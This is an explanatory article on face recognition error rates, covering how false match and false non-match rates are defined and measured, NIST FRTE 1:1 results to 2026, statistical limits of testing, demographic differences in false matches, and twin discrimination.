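# Face recognition error rates in controlled tests, and why they do not protect against targeted attack

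## What do false acceptance and false rejection rates measure?

Face verification software checks whether two face images show the same person. An airport gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and a bank compares a new customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The software can reject the right person or accept the wrong one, and testers count these errors separately. The headline figure is usually how often a system rejects the right person when testers fix its rate of accepting strangers at a low value, such as one in a million.

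The one-in-a-million figure applies to strangers who are not trying to pass for anyone else. It puts no limit on how often someone can succeed by choosing or making an image in order to be accepted as another person.

### From a photograph to a decision

The main reference for biometric testing is the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). It describes a verification system as a chain of capture, signal processing, comparison and decision.

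A person first enrols, and the system stores a reference for later comparison. The reference may be a photograph (as on a passport) or a set of numbers computed from one. When someone later claims to be that person, a camera takes a new picture, and the software finds the face in it and checks that the picture is good enough to use.

A recognition model then turns the picture into a template, a vector of numbers. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), many of the best current systems give every template a length of one, so each face image becomes a point on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. A good model puts images of the same person close together on that surface and images of different people far apart.

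The similarity score measures how close two templates are. It is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which for vectors of length one is easy to compute: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Two identical templates score 1, and two templates at right angles score 0. (Paik and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is one minus this number, so for them a small value means a likely match.)

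Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold, accepting the claim if the score reaches it and rejecting the claim otherwise. At a threshold of 0.40, the system accepts any two templates less than about 66 degrees apart, and at 0.30 it accepts anything up to about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so 66 degrees is unusually close. The score is not a probability, so 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance that the two images show the same person, and a score of 0.40 may not mean the same thing from one model to another.

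### Two rates and one threshold

To test a matcher, testers take a large collection of images whose identities they know and run two kinds of comparison. Some pairs show the same person and some show different people (the standards call these "mated" and "non-mated" comparisons). Every pair gets a score. For a threshold T, the two error rates are then simple proportions:

FNMR(T) = same-person scores below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

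FMR(T) = different-person scores at or above T ÷ all different-person comparisons

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) use the terms false non-match rate (FNMR) and false match rate (FMR) for the public test they run at NIST, the US standards institute.

Plotted on one axis, the different-person scores form a hump on the left and the same-person scores form one on the right. The humps overlap a little because some strangers look alike and some people photograph badly. The threshold is a vertical line through the overlap. FMR is the part of the left hump that lies to the right of the line, and FNMR is the part of the right hump that lies to the left of it. Moving the line to the right lets fewer strangers through but rejects more genuine matches, and moving it to the left does the reverse. Lowering both rates at once requires moving the humps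 further apart, for example with a better model or better pictures.

In an invented example, a tester runs 10,000 same-person comparisons and 1,000,000 different-person comparisons. At a threshold of 0.30, the matcher makes 10 false non-matches and 100 false matches, so FNMR is 0.1% and FMR is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At 0.40, it makes 20 false non-matches and one false match, so FNMR doubles to 0.2% and FMR falls a hundredfold to one in a million.

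In practice, testers usually choose an FMR first, use the different-person scores to find the threshold that produces it, and then count how many same-person scores fall below that threshold. For an FMR of one in 10,000, the threshold is the score that only the top 0.01% of different-person pairs reach. This is why testers report results as "FNMR at an FMR of 0.0001".

Plotting FMR on the horizontal axis and FNMR on the vertical axis for every threshold gives an error trade-off curve, also called a detection error trade-off (DET) curve. Each point on it is one threshold, and the invented matcher's curve passes through (0.01%, 0.1%) and (0.0001%, 0.2%). The axes are normally logarithmic because linear axes squash the curves of good systems into the corner near zero. A matcher whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better on those images, but the curves often cross.

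Suppose the maker of the invented matcher advertises it as "99.9% accurate". At a threshold of 0.30, this is true in the sense that the matcher accepts 99.9% of the right people. At 0.40 it accepts 99.8% of them. At the lowest possible threshold it would accept all of them, but also every stranger. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from the accuracy figure unless the maker also states the FMR.

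"Accurate" might instead mean the share of all comparisons that the matcher gets right, but this is a worse definition. At a threshold of 0.30, the invented matcher makes 110 mistakes in 1,010,000 comparisons, so it is 99.99% accurate. But a broken matcher that rejected everybody would still be right 1,000,000 times, and so 99% accurate, because the test has a hundred times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs. A different mix of pairs would change this accuracy figure even if the matcher stayed the same.

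A false rejection rate reported without its false match rate (FMR) can be very misleading, as the tables in Grother and colleagues show. On visa photographs, at an FMR of one in 10,000, the algorithm trueface-000 rejected 0.69% of same-person pairs and ulsee-001 rejected 0.80%, so anyone choosing on those figures would have picked trueface-000. At an FMR of one in a million, however, trueface-000 rejected 43% and ulsee-001 rejected 2.5%. These algorithms date from 2020 or before, so their results are no guide to what current ones can do.

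ISO/IEC require testers to report FNMR together with the FMR at the same threshold. They also advise against single-number summaries such as the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. A matcher with an equal error rate of 0.5% accepts one stranger in 200 at that threshold, and a bank or border agency is unlikely to want that setting.

A rate as low as one in a million is also hard to measure. The single false match at 0.40 in the invented example is weak evidence of the true rate, as two rules of thumb from ISO/IEC show. If n independent comparisons produce no errors, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, so supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million comparisons without a false match. To be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one, the tester needs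 at least 30 errors, which at one in a million takes about thirty million comparisons.

Each strictly independent comparison needs two new people, so three million comparisons would need six million people, and nobody recruits that many for a test. Testers instead compare everyone with everyone else, which gives about five billion pairs from 100,000 people. NIST's visa test had around 100,000 people and 10 billion different-person comparisons. Because the same faces are reused, these pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would, so Grother and colleagues do not extend their curves all the way down to 3/n.

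### Comparisons and whole transactions

FMR and FNMR cover only comparisons that took place. If a traveller at a gate looks away or the light is poor, the software may fail to find a face or may reject the picture. This failure to acquire produces no template and no score, so neither rate includes it, even though it leaves the traveller waiting at the gate.

The false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) are calculated over whole transactions. FAR is the share of transactions with a false identity claim that the system accepts, and FRR is the share with a true claim that it rejects. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) adopts these ISO/IEC definitions. Accredited laboratories follow the requirements when they test biometric sign-in and selfie checks for certification by the Alliance, an industry body.

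If a transaction allows only one attempt, the two pairs of rates are linked through the failure-to-acquire rate, FTA:

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA)

FRR = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

An impostor gets in only if the system captures a usable image and then wrongly matches it. The system rejects the right person if the capture fails, or if it succeeds but the system misses the match. ISO/IEC 19795-1 gives the same two formulas in clauses 9.5.2 and 9.5.3, with the failure-to-acquire rate written as FTAR.

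Suppose now that the invented system also fails to acquire a usable image in 1% of attempts, whoever is standing there. The four rates come out like this:

| Rate | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| FNMR | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% | 20 / 10,000 = 0.2% |
| FMR | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% | 1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001% |
| FRR | 1% + 0.1% × 0.99 = 1.099% | 1% + 0.2% × 0.99 = 1.198% |
| FAR | 0.01% × 0.99 = 0.0099% | 0.0001% × 0.99 = 0.000099% |

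FAR hardly differs from FMR here, but at the lower threshold FRR is eleven times FNMR, and nearly all of the FRR comes from the camera and the quality check. A buyer who read the FNMR as the share of customers turned away would greatly underestimate that share. Under these formulas, a system that refused half of all pictures would halve its FAR without matching faces any better. That is one reason ISO/IEC want all of these rates measured at the same quality setting.

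Many older reports use FAR and FRR to mean FMR and FNMR, so it is worth checking whether a quoted figure includes failures to acquire and how many attempts it allows. The error rate for several attempts can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one, because the attempts are not independent. Somebody whose glasses or badly lit face caused the first failure will probably fail again a few seconds later. If the invented system at 0.30 allowed three independent tries, it would reject the right person about once in 750,000 transactions (1.099% cubed), but the real rate would probably be higher. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to measure multi-attempt rates directly from real sequences of attempts.

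All four rates exclude people whom the system could not enrol. When two products differ in how many people they fail to enrol, it is fairer to compare what ISO/IEC call generalized rates, which typically count every later attempt by those people as a rejection.

These error rates are for verification, where the system compares a new image with the record of the person someone claims to be. One-to-many identification compares the image with a whole database, so the chance of at least one false match grows with the number of comparisons. With an FMR of one in a million and a million independent comparisons per search, about 63% of searches for a person who is not in the database would return at least one false match.

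### Controlled conditions and the zero-effort impostor

An error rate depends as much on the images tested as on the matcher. In "controlled" conditions, the subject cooperates and faces the camera squarely, the light is even, and the camera is good enough to give a sharp picture. Visa photographs come close to this, and Grother and colleagues describe the pose in them as generally excellent.

Their other image sets were taken under less controlled conditions. At border crossings, an attendant works under time pressure to point the camera at a cooperating traveller. Heads are tilted, strong light from behind leaves some faces too dark, and the eyes are on average only 38 pixels apart, compared with 69 in the visa pictures. Their "wild" set has many press-style photographs, with faces turned well away from the camera and sometimes hidden behind hair or hands.

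Poor conditions mostly cause more failures to acquire and a higher FNMR. According to ISO/IEC, noisy images sometimes raise FMR too, because they can allow spurious matches. The time between enrolment and verification also matters, because faces change.

The test itself is also controlled. NIST runs algorithms on stored images, which ISO/IEC call a technology evaluation. Anyone with the same images can repeat the test exactly, so it is a good way to compare algorithms. But it involves no live camera or users, so it can measure FMR and FNMR but not the FAR and FRR of a particular gate or app. Measuring those requires testing the complete system with people using it.

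FMR describes the behaviour of zero-effort impostors, people whom the system compares with someone else's record and who make no attempt to resemble that person. In a live test, volunteers present their own faces as they would to verify themselves, and the system compares them with other people's references. ISO/IEC give the example of a volunteer who signs his own name, which the system compares with somebody else's signature. A test on stored images has no volunteers, and the "impostor" is a pair of photographs of two different people. Grother and colleagues call their visa comparisons fully zero-effort because they paired people without regard to sex or age.

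If the people in the test are representative of those the system will encounter in use, FMR is also the chance that such an impostor gets through on one comparison. Paik and colleagues call this impostor the weakest adversary. Different-person comparisons were once known as "impostor trials" but are now called "non-mated comparison trials" in the standards. According to a note in the ISO/IEC definitions, which FIDO Alliance reproduces, "they do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". ISO/IEC 19795-1 does not cover people who deliberately try to subvert a system.

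## How accurate is face verification in controlled conditions?

US government programmes have tested face recognition since 1993. Five of their results often appear together as a measure of progress. They are false non-match rates (FNMR) of 0.79, 0.54, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.003, each from a leading algorithm at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001. This means that, when set to accept one stranger in a thousand, the software rejected 79% of pairs of photos of the same person in 1993 and 0.3% in 2010.

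The numbers are genuine. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Report on the Evaluation of 2D Still-Image Face Recognition Algorithms*, give all five in their account of NIST's 2010 test, along with a sixth that the short version leaves out. But they come from three different collections of photographs:

| Year | Photographs | Algorithm | FNMR at FMR 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | FERET (laboratory) | Eigenfaces, with eye positions supplied | 0.79 |
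| 1997 | FERET (laboratory) | University of Southern California | 0.54 |
| 2002 | US visa applicants | Leading commercial entries | 0.20 |
| 2006 | US visa applicants | Toshiba | 0.026 |
| 2006 | University of Notre Dame (laboratory) | Neven Vision | 0.01 |
| 2010 | US visa applicants | NEC | 0.003 |

The 1993 figure was reconstructed using a later implementation of eigenfaces, an early method that describes a face as a weighted sum of standard patterns. Someone had to give the software the eye positions. The 1997 algorithm located the eyes automatically and cut the error by about a third on the same photographs.

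In 2002 the test switched to visa photographs. Grother and colleagues argue that the two collections are comparable because a baseline algorithm does about equally well on both. That reasonably supports a rough comparison, but it can't show how much of the drop from 0.54 to 0.20 came from better software.

The 0.01 for 2006 comes from high-resolution pictures taken in a laboratory under controlled lighting. The text of the report gives 0.008, which its chart rounds up. The best result on the visa photographs that year was 0.026. The series 0.20, 0.01 and 0.003 therefore mixes two kinds of image, since the first and last figures come from visa photographs and the middle one from laboratory portraits.

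Only three values in the series, 0.20, 0.026 and 0.003, are directly comparable, and slides by NIST (2010) give the same three. The error rate fell 67-fold over those eight years and about 260-fold from 1993 to 2010. The report calls the 260-fold improvement "roughly three orders-of-magnitude", though it is closer to two and a half.

These visa photographs were small and heavily compressed, averaging under 10 kilobytes, but well controlled in other ways. Applicants cooperated, photographers followed a specification, and officials could reject bad pictures. NIST used only adults with at least three photographs on file, which skewed the set towards young men. The 2010 algorithms did worse on police mugshots, where heads were often tilted and lighting varied. Phillips, Grother and Micheals likewise restrict their claim of a long fall in error rates to frontal faces in still pictures with consistent,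 studio-like lighting.

### How NIST runs the current test

NIST's current test began in February 2017 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to its *Face Technology Evaluations*, NIST has since split the programme in two, and the half that deals with identity is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Its verification track, FRTE 1:1, has no closing date. Developers can submit a new algorithm every three months, and NIST keeps updating a public table of results.

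A developer sends NIST its algorithm as a compiled program with a standard software interface. NIST runs the program on its own computers without seeing how it works. The templates are in the developer's own secret format, so NIST measures accuracy from the similarity scores.

The test photographs come from real visa applications, arrests and border crossings. NIST does not release them, so developers can't train on them. But developers can still use each new score to see whether their latest changes helped on NIST's photographs. *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, a trade-press article in Biometric Update on the October and November 2026 updates, reports 23 submissions from one developer, Paravision. Repeated feedback can't fully explain today's low error rates, though, because TrueSight Laboratories tied for first place on three image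 types with its first algorithm.

NIST fixes a false match rate (FMR) for each image type and sets each algorithm's threshold to produce that rate. This makes the comparison fair, because the algorithms score on different scales.

NIST also sets the threshold after seeing the scores, with every identity known. A bank or border agency has to choose its threshold beforehand, and its pictures may differ from NIST's. In 2010 Grother and colleagues tested the effect of changing the pictures in one-to-many searches. They took thresholds that gave a chosen number of false candidates on mugshots and applied them to visa photographs. Three of the four algorithms returned fewer false candidates than on mugshots, and the fourth returned many more. An agency that takes a threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million on one kind of photograph and uses it on another may therefore get a very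 different rate.

### Results in autumn 2026

Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part in the test, summarizes NIST's table in *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. This version is dated 19 October 2026 and also includes the company's record of the March 2023 results. "Border" photographs come from staffed border crossings and "kiosk" photographs from unstaffed machines.

| Comparison | FMR | Best FNMR, March 2023 | Best FNMR, autumn 2026 | Median FNMR, October 2026 |
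|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa–visa | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | not listed |
| Mugshot–mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa–border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa–border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border–border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
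| Border–kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.94% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The median is the middle result when each developer has one algorithm in the table. By October, Neurotechnology no longer listed visa–visa among its six comparisons. The 2026 visa–visa figure comes from the September update, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). That article gives no FMR for visa–visa, so the FMR in the table is from the 2023 record.

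On good photographs, the best algorithms now reject fewer than two genuine pairs in a thousand. The visa–visa result is the closest modern counterpart to the 2010 result because both use US visa photographs, though not the same ones. The best FNMR fell from 0.3% to 0.06% between the two, even though the later FMR was a thousand times lower.

Ageing also affects the most accurate algorithms much less than it used to. In 2010, error rates on mugshots roughly doubled when the photographs were taken eight years apart. In 2026, the lowest error rate on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart is 0.19%, about the same as on mugshots in general.

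Most buyers will not get the best algorithm, however, and the difference can be large. The median FNMR is about twice the best on mugshots, but 17 times the best on border–border. Turning the head by 45 degrees or more raises the best algorithm's FNMR only from 0.14% to 0.24%, but it multiplies the median FNMR by five.

The press reports mostly agree with this table. Biometric Update's account of the October and November updates gives the same best results for mugshots, visa–border and border–border. For kiosks, however, it puts SenseTime first, at 3.72% with an FMR of one in a million, while Neurotechnology has a best result of 3.34% at one in 100,000.

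Neurotechnology's FMR is probably correct, because the company goes through NIST's table column by column and gave the same FMR for kiosk photographs in 2023. It's less clear why the best results differ. Most leading developers in Biometric Update's list fall between 3.7% and 4.2%, so "a little under 4%" is a safe figure for a leading algorithm.

Biometric Update also reported some much lower error rates from the September update, including 0.16% for Cloudwalk on border–border and 0.53% for a newcomer, Sparktex, on kiosks. Neither result appears among the leaders in October or November, when Cloudwalk's border–border figure was 0.32%. NIST's table shows one algorithm per developer, so a different Cloudwalk version may be the one listed. Sparktex's result is harder to explain. Its error rate was about a seventh of the next lowest, and it would be unwise to treat it as the state of the art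 without confirmation.

### What the kiosk results show

Comparing border–border with border–kiosk shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost when the picture is not controlled. Both tests use a photograph from a staffed border crossing. Border–border compares it with a second photograph of that kind, while border–kiosk compares it with a picture taken by an unsupervised machine.

The best FNMR rises from 0.28% in the first test to 3.34% in the kiosk test, a factor of about 12. If 10,000 genuine travellers each had one attempt, 28 would fail in the first test and 334 in the second. The kiosk test also allows ten times as many false matches. At an FMR of one in a million, its FNMR would be the same or higher, so the gap would be at least this wide.

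Kiosk users cooperate, but nobody is there to tell them where to stand or look. According to Neurotechnology, many of the faces point well downwards, some are partly outside the frame, and some pictures have other people in the background. In March 2023 the best FNMR on kiosk photographs was 3.94%, against 2.93% on NIST's "wild" set of press-style pictures, also at a false match rate of one in 100,000. The kiosk pictures were apparently harder to match than photographs of people who were not posing for an identity check.

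Better software has closed little of this gap. The best kiosk result improved by about 15% between 2023 and 2026, but the two results may not be comparable, because Neurotechnology describes the earlier test as matching kiosk photographs with each other. An operator would probably gain more from positioning the camera better, or having staff ask travellers to look up, than from replacing one leading algorithm with another.

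### How testers establish a rate of one in a million

Under the two rules of thumb in ISO/IEC 19795-1, a test needs three million comparisons without an error to support a claimed error rate of one in a million, or about thirty million to estimate that rate.

Suppose the true FMR is p and a tester makes N independent comparisons. The chance of seeing no false match at all is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

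(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Under the "rule of three", if the true error rate were higher than 3/N, a test of N comparisons would be error-free less than one time in twenty.

A tester who wants an estimate of the error rate, rather than just an upper limit, needs to see some errors. When errors are rare and independent, a count that averages k has a standard deviation of about √k. For k = 30 that is 5.5, or 18% of the count. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so its margin is 1.645 × 18%, or about 30%. This is the "rule of 30", under which a tester needs to see 30 errors to get a 30% margin.

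Comparing every person with every other produces 30,027,375 pairs from only 7,750 people, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 7,749 of them and some faces are much easier than average to confuse with others. If one person with such a face appeared in ten of the 30 false matches, replacing that person with another volunteer could cut the estimated FMR by a third. The formula does not account for this and would still give a margin of 30%.

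Grother and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the same list of comparisons and measuring how much the error rate varies. The method assumes that the comparisons are independent. They concluded that it probably understates the variation in some cases, but did not estimate by how much. One remedy is to resample people instead of pairs, so that all the comparisons involving one person are included or left out together.

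This matters more at stricter FMRs. In each of the 12 groups in the 2010 visa test, comparing 6,000 images with the records of 3,000 strangers gives 18 million scores. An FMR of 0.001 corresponds to 18,000 false matches, which is plenty for setting a threshold. At an FMR of one in a million, there would be only 18, and a few confusable faces could move the threshold noticeably.

An error in the FMR may barely change the FNMR that NIST publishes. For the invented matcher in the previous section, FNMR only doubled when FMR became a hundred times stricter. If its error curve is straight on logarithmic axes, a 30% error in the FMR would change its FNMR by about 4%, for example from 0.200% to 0.208%. But a weaker algorithm can have a much steeper curve. The FNMR of trueface-000 went from 0.69% to 43% over the same hundredfold change, so the same 30% error would change it by about a quarter.

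A measured false non-match rate (FNMR) has a margin of error, which matters when leading algorithms differ by 0.01 percentage points. To measure an FNMR of about 0.20% to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 770,000 independent same-person comparisons. Differences between algorithms are somewhat easier to establish, because the algorithms all run on the same pairs and tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, I would want a gap of more than 0.01 points before calling one algorithm better than another.

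These margins account only for chance, not for differences between the people in the test and the people who will use the system. Those differences matter because FMR varies between demographic groups.

### Are the tests nearly solved?

The best results in the table barely changed between March 2023 and October 2026. Brendan Klare argues in the slides *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) that some of NIST's tests on constrained photographs are saturated, meaning that they can no longer separate the best algorithms or show much progress. Klare works for ROC, a vendor whose algorithms rank near the top of several of these tests.

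He compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The two groups performed about equally on mugshots. The newer group's error rate was lower by a factor of about 1.5 on visa–border, 1.3 on border–kiosk, and more than three where heads were turned by over 45 degrees. He reports that error rates fell exponentially from 2017 to 2022 and only linearly from 2023.

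Klare asks whether the remaining mugshot errors come from identical twins, unusable pictures or mistakes in the records. He suggests that if all the best algorithms give the same "wrong" answer about a pair, the label may be incorrect. He would like NIST to examine these cases and publish what it finds.

NIST's own experience makes wrong labels a serious possibility. In 2019 it replaced its original mugshot set with one whose identity labels were much more reliable. Grother and colleagues, in their 2020 report on the ongoing test, say that measured FNMRs fell substantially as a result, which means that some errors previously attributed to the algorithms were labeling errors. If 0.1% of the pairs labeled as the same person show two different people, even a perfect matcher will reject those pairs and get an FNMR of 0.1%.

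As a remedy, Klare proposes measuring FNMR at much lower FMRs, one in ten million and one in 100 million. He points out that NIST's identification test still separates the leading algorithms on mugshots. That test is much stricter. If a search of a million records may produce a false match only 0.3% of the time, each comparison needs an FMR of about three in a billion.

Klare acknowledges that this would need a lot of data. By the rule of 30, measuring a false match rate (FMR) of one in ten million takes 300 million comparisons, and measuring one in 100 million takes three billion. Pairing everyone in a group of about 24,500 people would give the first number of comparisons, and a group of about 77,500 would give the second, so NIST's existing collections are large enough in principle.

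Correct labels would be harder to get. An FMR of one in 100 million allows 30 matches among three billion pairs labeled as different people. If 30 people appear in the records under two names each, a good matcher will correctly match their photos, but all 30 matches will be counted as false. The testers would then set the threshold too high, and every algorithm's FNMR would look worse than it is.

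ROC has a commercial interest in this proposal. Klare says that dozens of vendors now offer top-tier accuracy, and a stricter test would give the strongest of them a way to stand out again. But the evidence for a plateau doesn't depend on his word, because the best results Neurotechnology recorded in 2023 and 2026 also show one. It is not yet clear whether lower FMRs would reveal useful differences or mostly twins and filing errors.

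Only the best algorithms have saturated these tests. From 30 November 2026, a developer new to NIST's identification test must first show an FNMR of 2.5% or less at an FMR of one in a million on the visa–border comparison. This limit is about 18 times the best result, yet about three in ten of the algorithms tested at that setting miss it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The share of developers shut out may be smaller, because the count includes many older algorithms and a developer needs only one that passes.

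NIST (2019) already expected developers to show high accuracy in verification before entering the identification test, but did not specify a minimum.

### What the test leaves out

FRTE 1:1 runs on stored photographs, so its results can look worse or better than those of a working system. At a real gate, a traveller can remove a hat and try again, and Grother and colleagues expected such second chances to make whole transactions more accurate than single comparisons. But stored photographs exclude anyone who gave up before the machine took one, which can make the results look better. The kiosk FNMR of 3.34% measures how well an algorithm handles kiosk pictures, and a particular kiosk could turn away a larger or smaller share of people.

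The test also doesn't compare selfies with identity documents, which is how many banks check new customers. These checks match a phone selfie, often taken in a badly lit room, with a photograph of a driving licence or passport. Klare says that no ongoing benchmark shows which vendor does this best. He suggests that visa–border might come close, since it also compares a formal portrait with a less formal picture. But an attendant takes the border photograph, and the kiosk results show how much worse matching can get without one. A vendor that quotes 0.14% for a selfie check is using a figure measured on a different task.

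Finally, the impostors in FRTE 1:1 are all zero-effort, meaning they do not try to pass as the person they are compared with, though they are usually of the same sex. Spoof detection needs separate tests. Klare's slides, which call for lower FMRs, also name injection attacks as the biggest threat to selfie checks. These attacks replace the camera's data with another image, which can be a genuine photograph of the victim. A matcher that accepts such a photograph makes no matching error, so even an FMR of one in 100 million does not measure this risk.

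## Which ordinary impostors are accepted more often than the quoted rate?

A quoted false match rate (FMR) is an average over pairs of people. It can vary greatly with the choice of pairs, even if the matcher, threshold and photo quality stay the same.

Testers often pair people at random, as NIST (2017) did for visa photographs, mugshots and selfies. Most random pairs are easy to tell apart because the two people differ in age or sex, such as a man of 25 and a woman of 70.

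Suppose a population divides evenly into two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth, which makes 50 groups. Two people drawn at random belong to the same group one time in 50. If a matcher accepts one in 20,000 pairs from the same group and no other pairs, its FMR over random pairs is 1/50 × 1/20,000, or one in a million. An impostor of the victim's own sex, age group and region of birth is accepted 50 times as often.

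More generally, if p_i is the share of impostors who belong to group i, and g_j is the share of enrolled people who belong to group j, then:

FMR = Σ_i Σ_j p_i × g_j × FMR_ij

Impostors who share the victim's age group, sex and country of birth are usually accepted much more often than average. NIST (2022) groups people by these three traits and tabulates FMR_ij, the rate at which the matcher accepts someone from group i as someone from group j, to predict false matches in database searches. The diagonal entries, FMR_jj, are the rates for impostors from the victim's own group.

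### How much does a shared sex, age or origin matter?

In 2019, Grother and colleagues tested how the false match rate (FMR) changes when impostors resemble their targets in country of birth, sex and age. They used 883,356 portraits of 696,288 people and made 195 billion comparisons between different people. For each algorithm, they used the threshold that had produced an FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, on a separate set of mugshots. They calculated average FMRs for eight kinds of pairing, from random pairs to pairs alike in all three traits. The portraits were sharp, frontal and taken against a white background, so poor photography is unlikely to explain any differences.

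*Face Recognition*, a set of slides for a talk by NIST's Patrick Grother (2026), shows how often an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in 2023 accepted pairs of different men at one fixed threshold. It accepted about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men in the same age range. When one man was Polish and the other Ghanaian, it accepted one pair in a million, the lowest rate on the chart.

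Sex and age have similarly large effects. In the slides, a Cloudwalk algorithm from December 2020 accepted about one in 76,000 pairs of Chinese men aged 20 to 35. The rate fell to about one in a million when one of the two was a woman in the same age group, and to below one in 500,000 when both were men but one was over 65.

### Which groups have the highest false match rates?

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, NIST currently compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, then measures FMR separately in 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes). Its table lists the lowest and highest of these rates for each algorithm, and the ratio between them.

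Grother's slides allow the same comparison for two algorithms across six countries:

| Algorithm | Low end | High end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics, March 2023 | 1 in 24,000 (Polish men aged 20–35) | 1 in 72 (Nigerian women over 65) | about 330 |
| Cloudwalk, December 2020 | 1 in 76,000 (Chinese men aged 20–35) | 1 in 150 (Indian women over 65) | about 500 |

Another slide gives one in 16,000 for the same Polish men, which would reduce the first ratio to about 220. Either way, the Innovatrics algorithm accepted pairs of Nigerian women over 65 more than 400 times as often as its nominal rate of one in 33,000. Even for the Polish men, the rate was above nominal.

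Both companies have since submitted newer versions, but large differences remain. In the September 2026 results, Biometric Update found that disparity was greatest among West Africans for 97.3% of algorithms, among women for 98.8% and among people aged 65 to 99 for 98.2%. It was most often lowest among Eastern Europeans, men and people aged 35 to 50. NIST's 2019 report also found higher false match rates in women, Africans, East Asians, the old and the very young.

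The same article compares algorithms by their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every group has the same FMR. The median was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25. Three algorithms that had just moved up the accuracy rankings scored 0.55 (Innovatrics), 0.68 (ROC) and 0.73 (SenseTime), so two of the three were more uneven than the median. (Biometric Update gives the overall FMR for these results as 0.0003, but NIST's own page says 0.00003.)

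A Gini coefficient doesn't give the chance of a false match, and an algorithm could have the same FMR for every group and still accept too many impostors in all of them. For security, the highest group FMR is more useful. Paravision, a vendor, claimed in 2024 that its highest group FMR was less than a fifth of the next best among the 25 most accurate vendors, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. If so, a buyer could reduce the highest group FMR considerably by choosing a different algorithm.

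### Why do false matches and false rejections have different causes?

False rejections depend strongly on image quality. According to NIST, a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin can raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) for those people. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people from an awkward angle, which can also raise their FNMR. NIST therefore measures group differences in FNMR by comparing medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits. Better lighting and an adjustable camera should reduce these differences.

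Better cameras will do much less to reduce group differences in FMR, which appear even in excellent photographs. These differences arise when an algorithm gives pairs of different people from one group higher similarity scores than such pairs from another. This may happen because the training images included too few people from the first group for the algorithm to learn to tell them apart well. Grother's observation that some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs on Chinese faces fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

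A small shift in the scores can change the FMR greatly because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. If different-person scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 4.01 standard deviations above the mean, the FMR is about one in 33,000. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only 3.01 standard deviations above that group's mean, and its FMR is about one in 770. A shift of 1.8 standard deviations gives about one in 74, close to the Innovatrics figure for Nigerian women over 65. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the shift.

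An operator can raise the threshold until the worst-affected group has an acceptable FMR, but every group will then have more false rejections. The operator can instead choose an algorithm with smaller differences between groups.

The division between the two causes isn't perfect, because poor images sometimes raise FMR too. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scores high against a different person's photograph. He also shows that FMR and FNMR both rise as heads turn further to the side.

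### Can face recognition tell twins apart?

In *Face Recognition Verification Accuracy on Distinguishing Twins* (2022), Hanaoka, Ngan, Grother and colleagues tested more than 200 algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. West Virginia University researchers took high-quality portraits of most of the pairs at the Twins Days festivals between 2010 and 2018. The other 152 pairs came from US immigration records, which had worse photographs and did not indicate whether the twins were identical.

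For each algorithm, they set the threshold to give an FMR of one in 10,000 on mugshots of unrelated people of the same sex. They highlight five algorithms that were among the most accurate on ordinary mugshots. These are the five algorithms' results on the festival portraits:

| Pair | Lowest FMR of the five | Highest FMR of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex (mugshots) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
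| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% | 99.6% |

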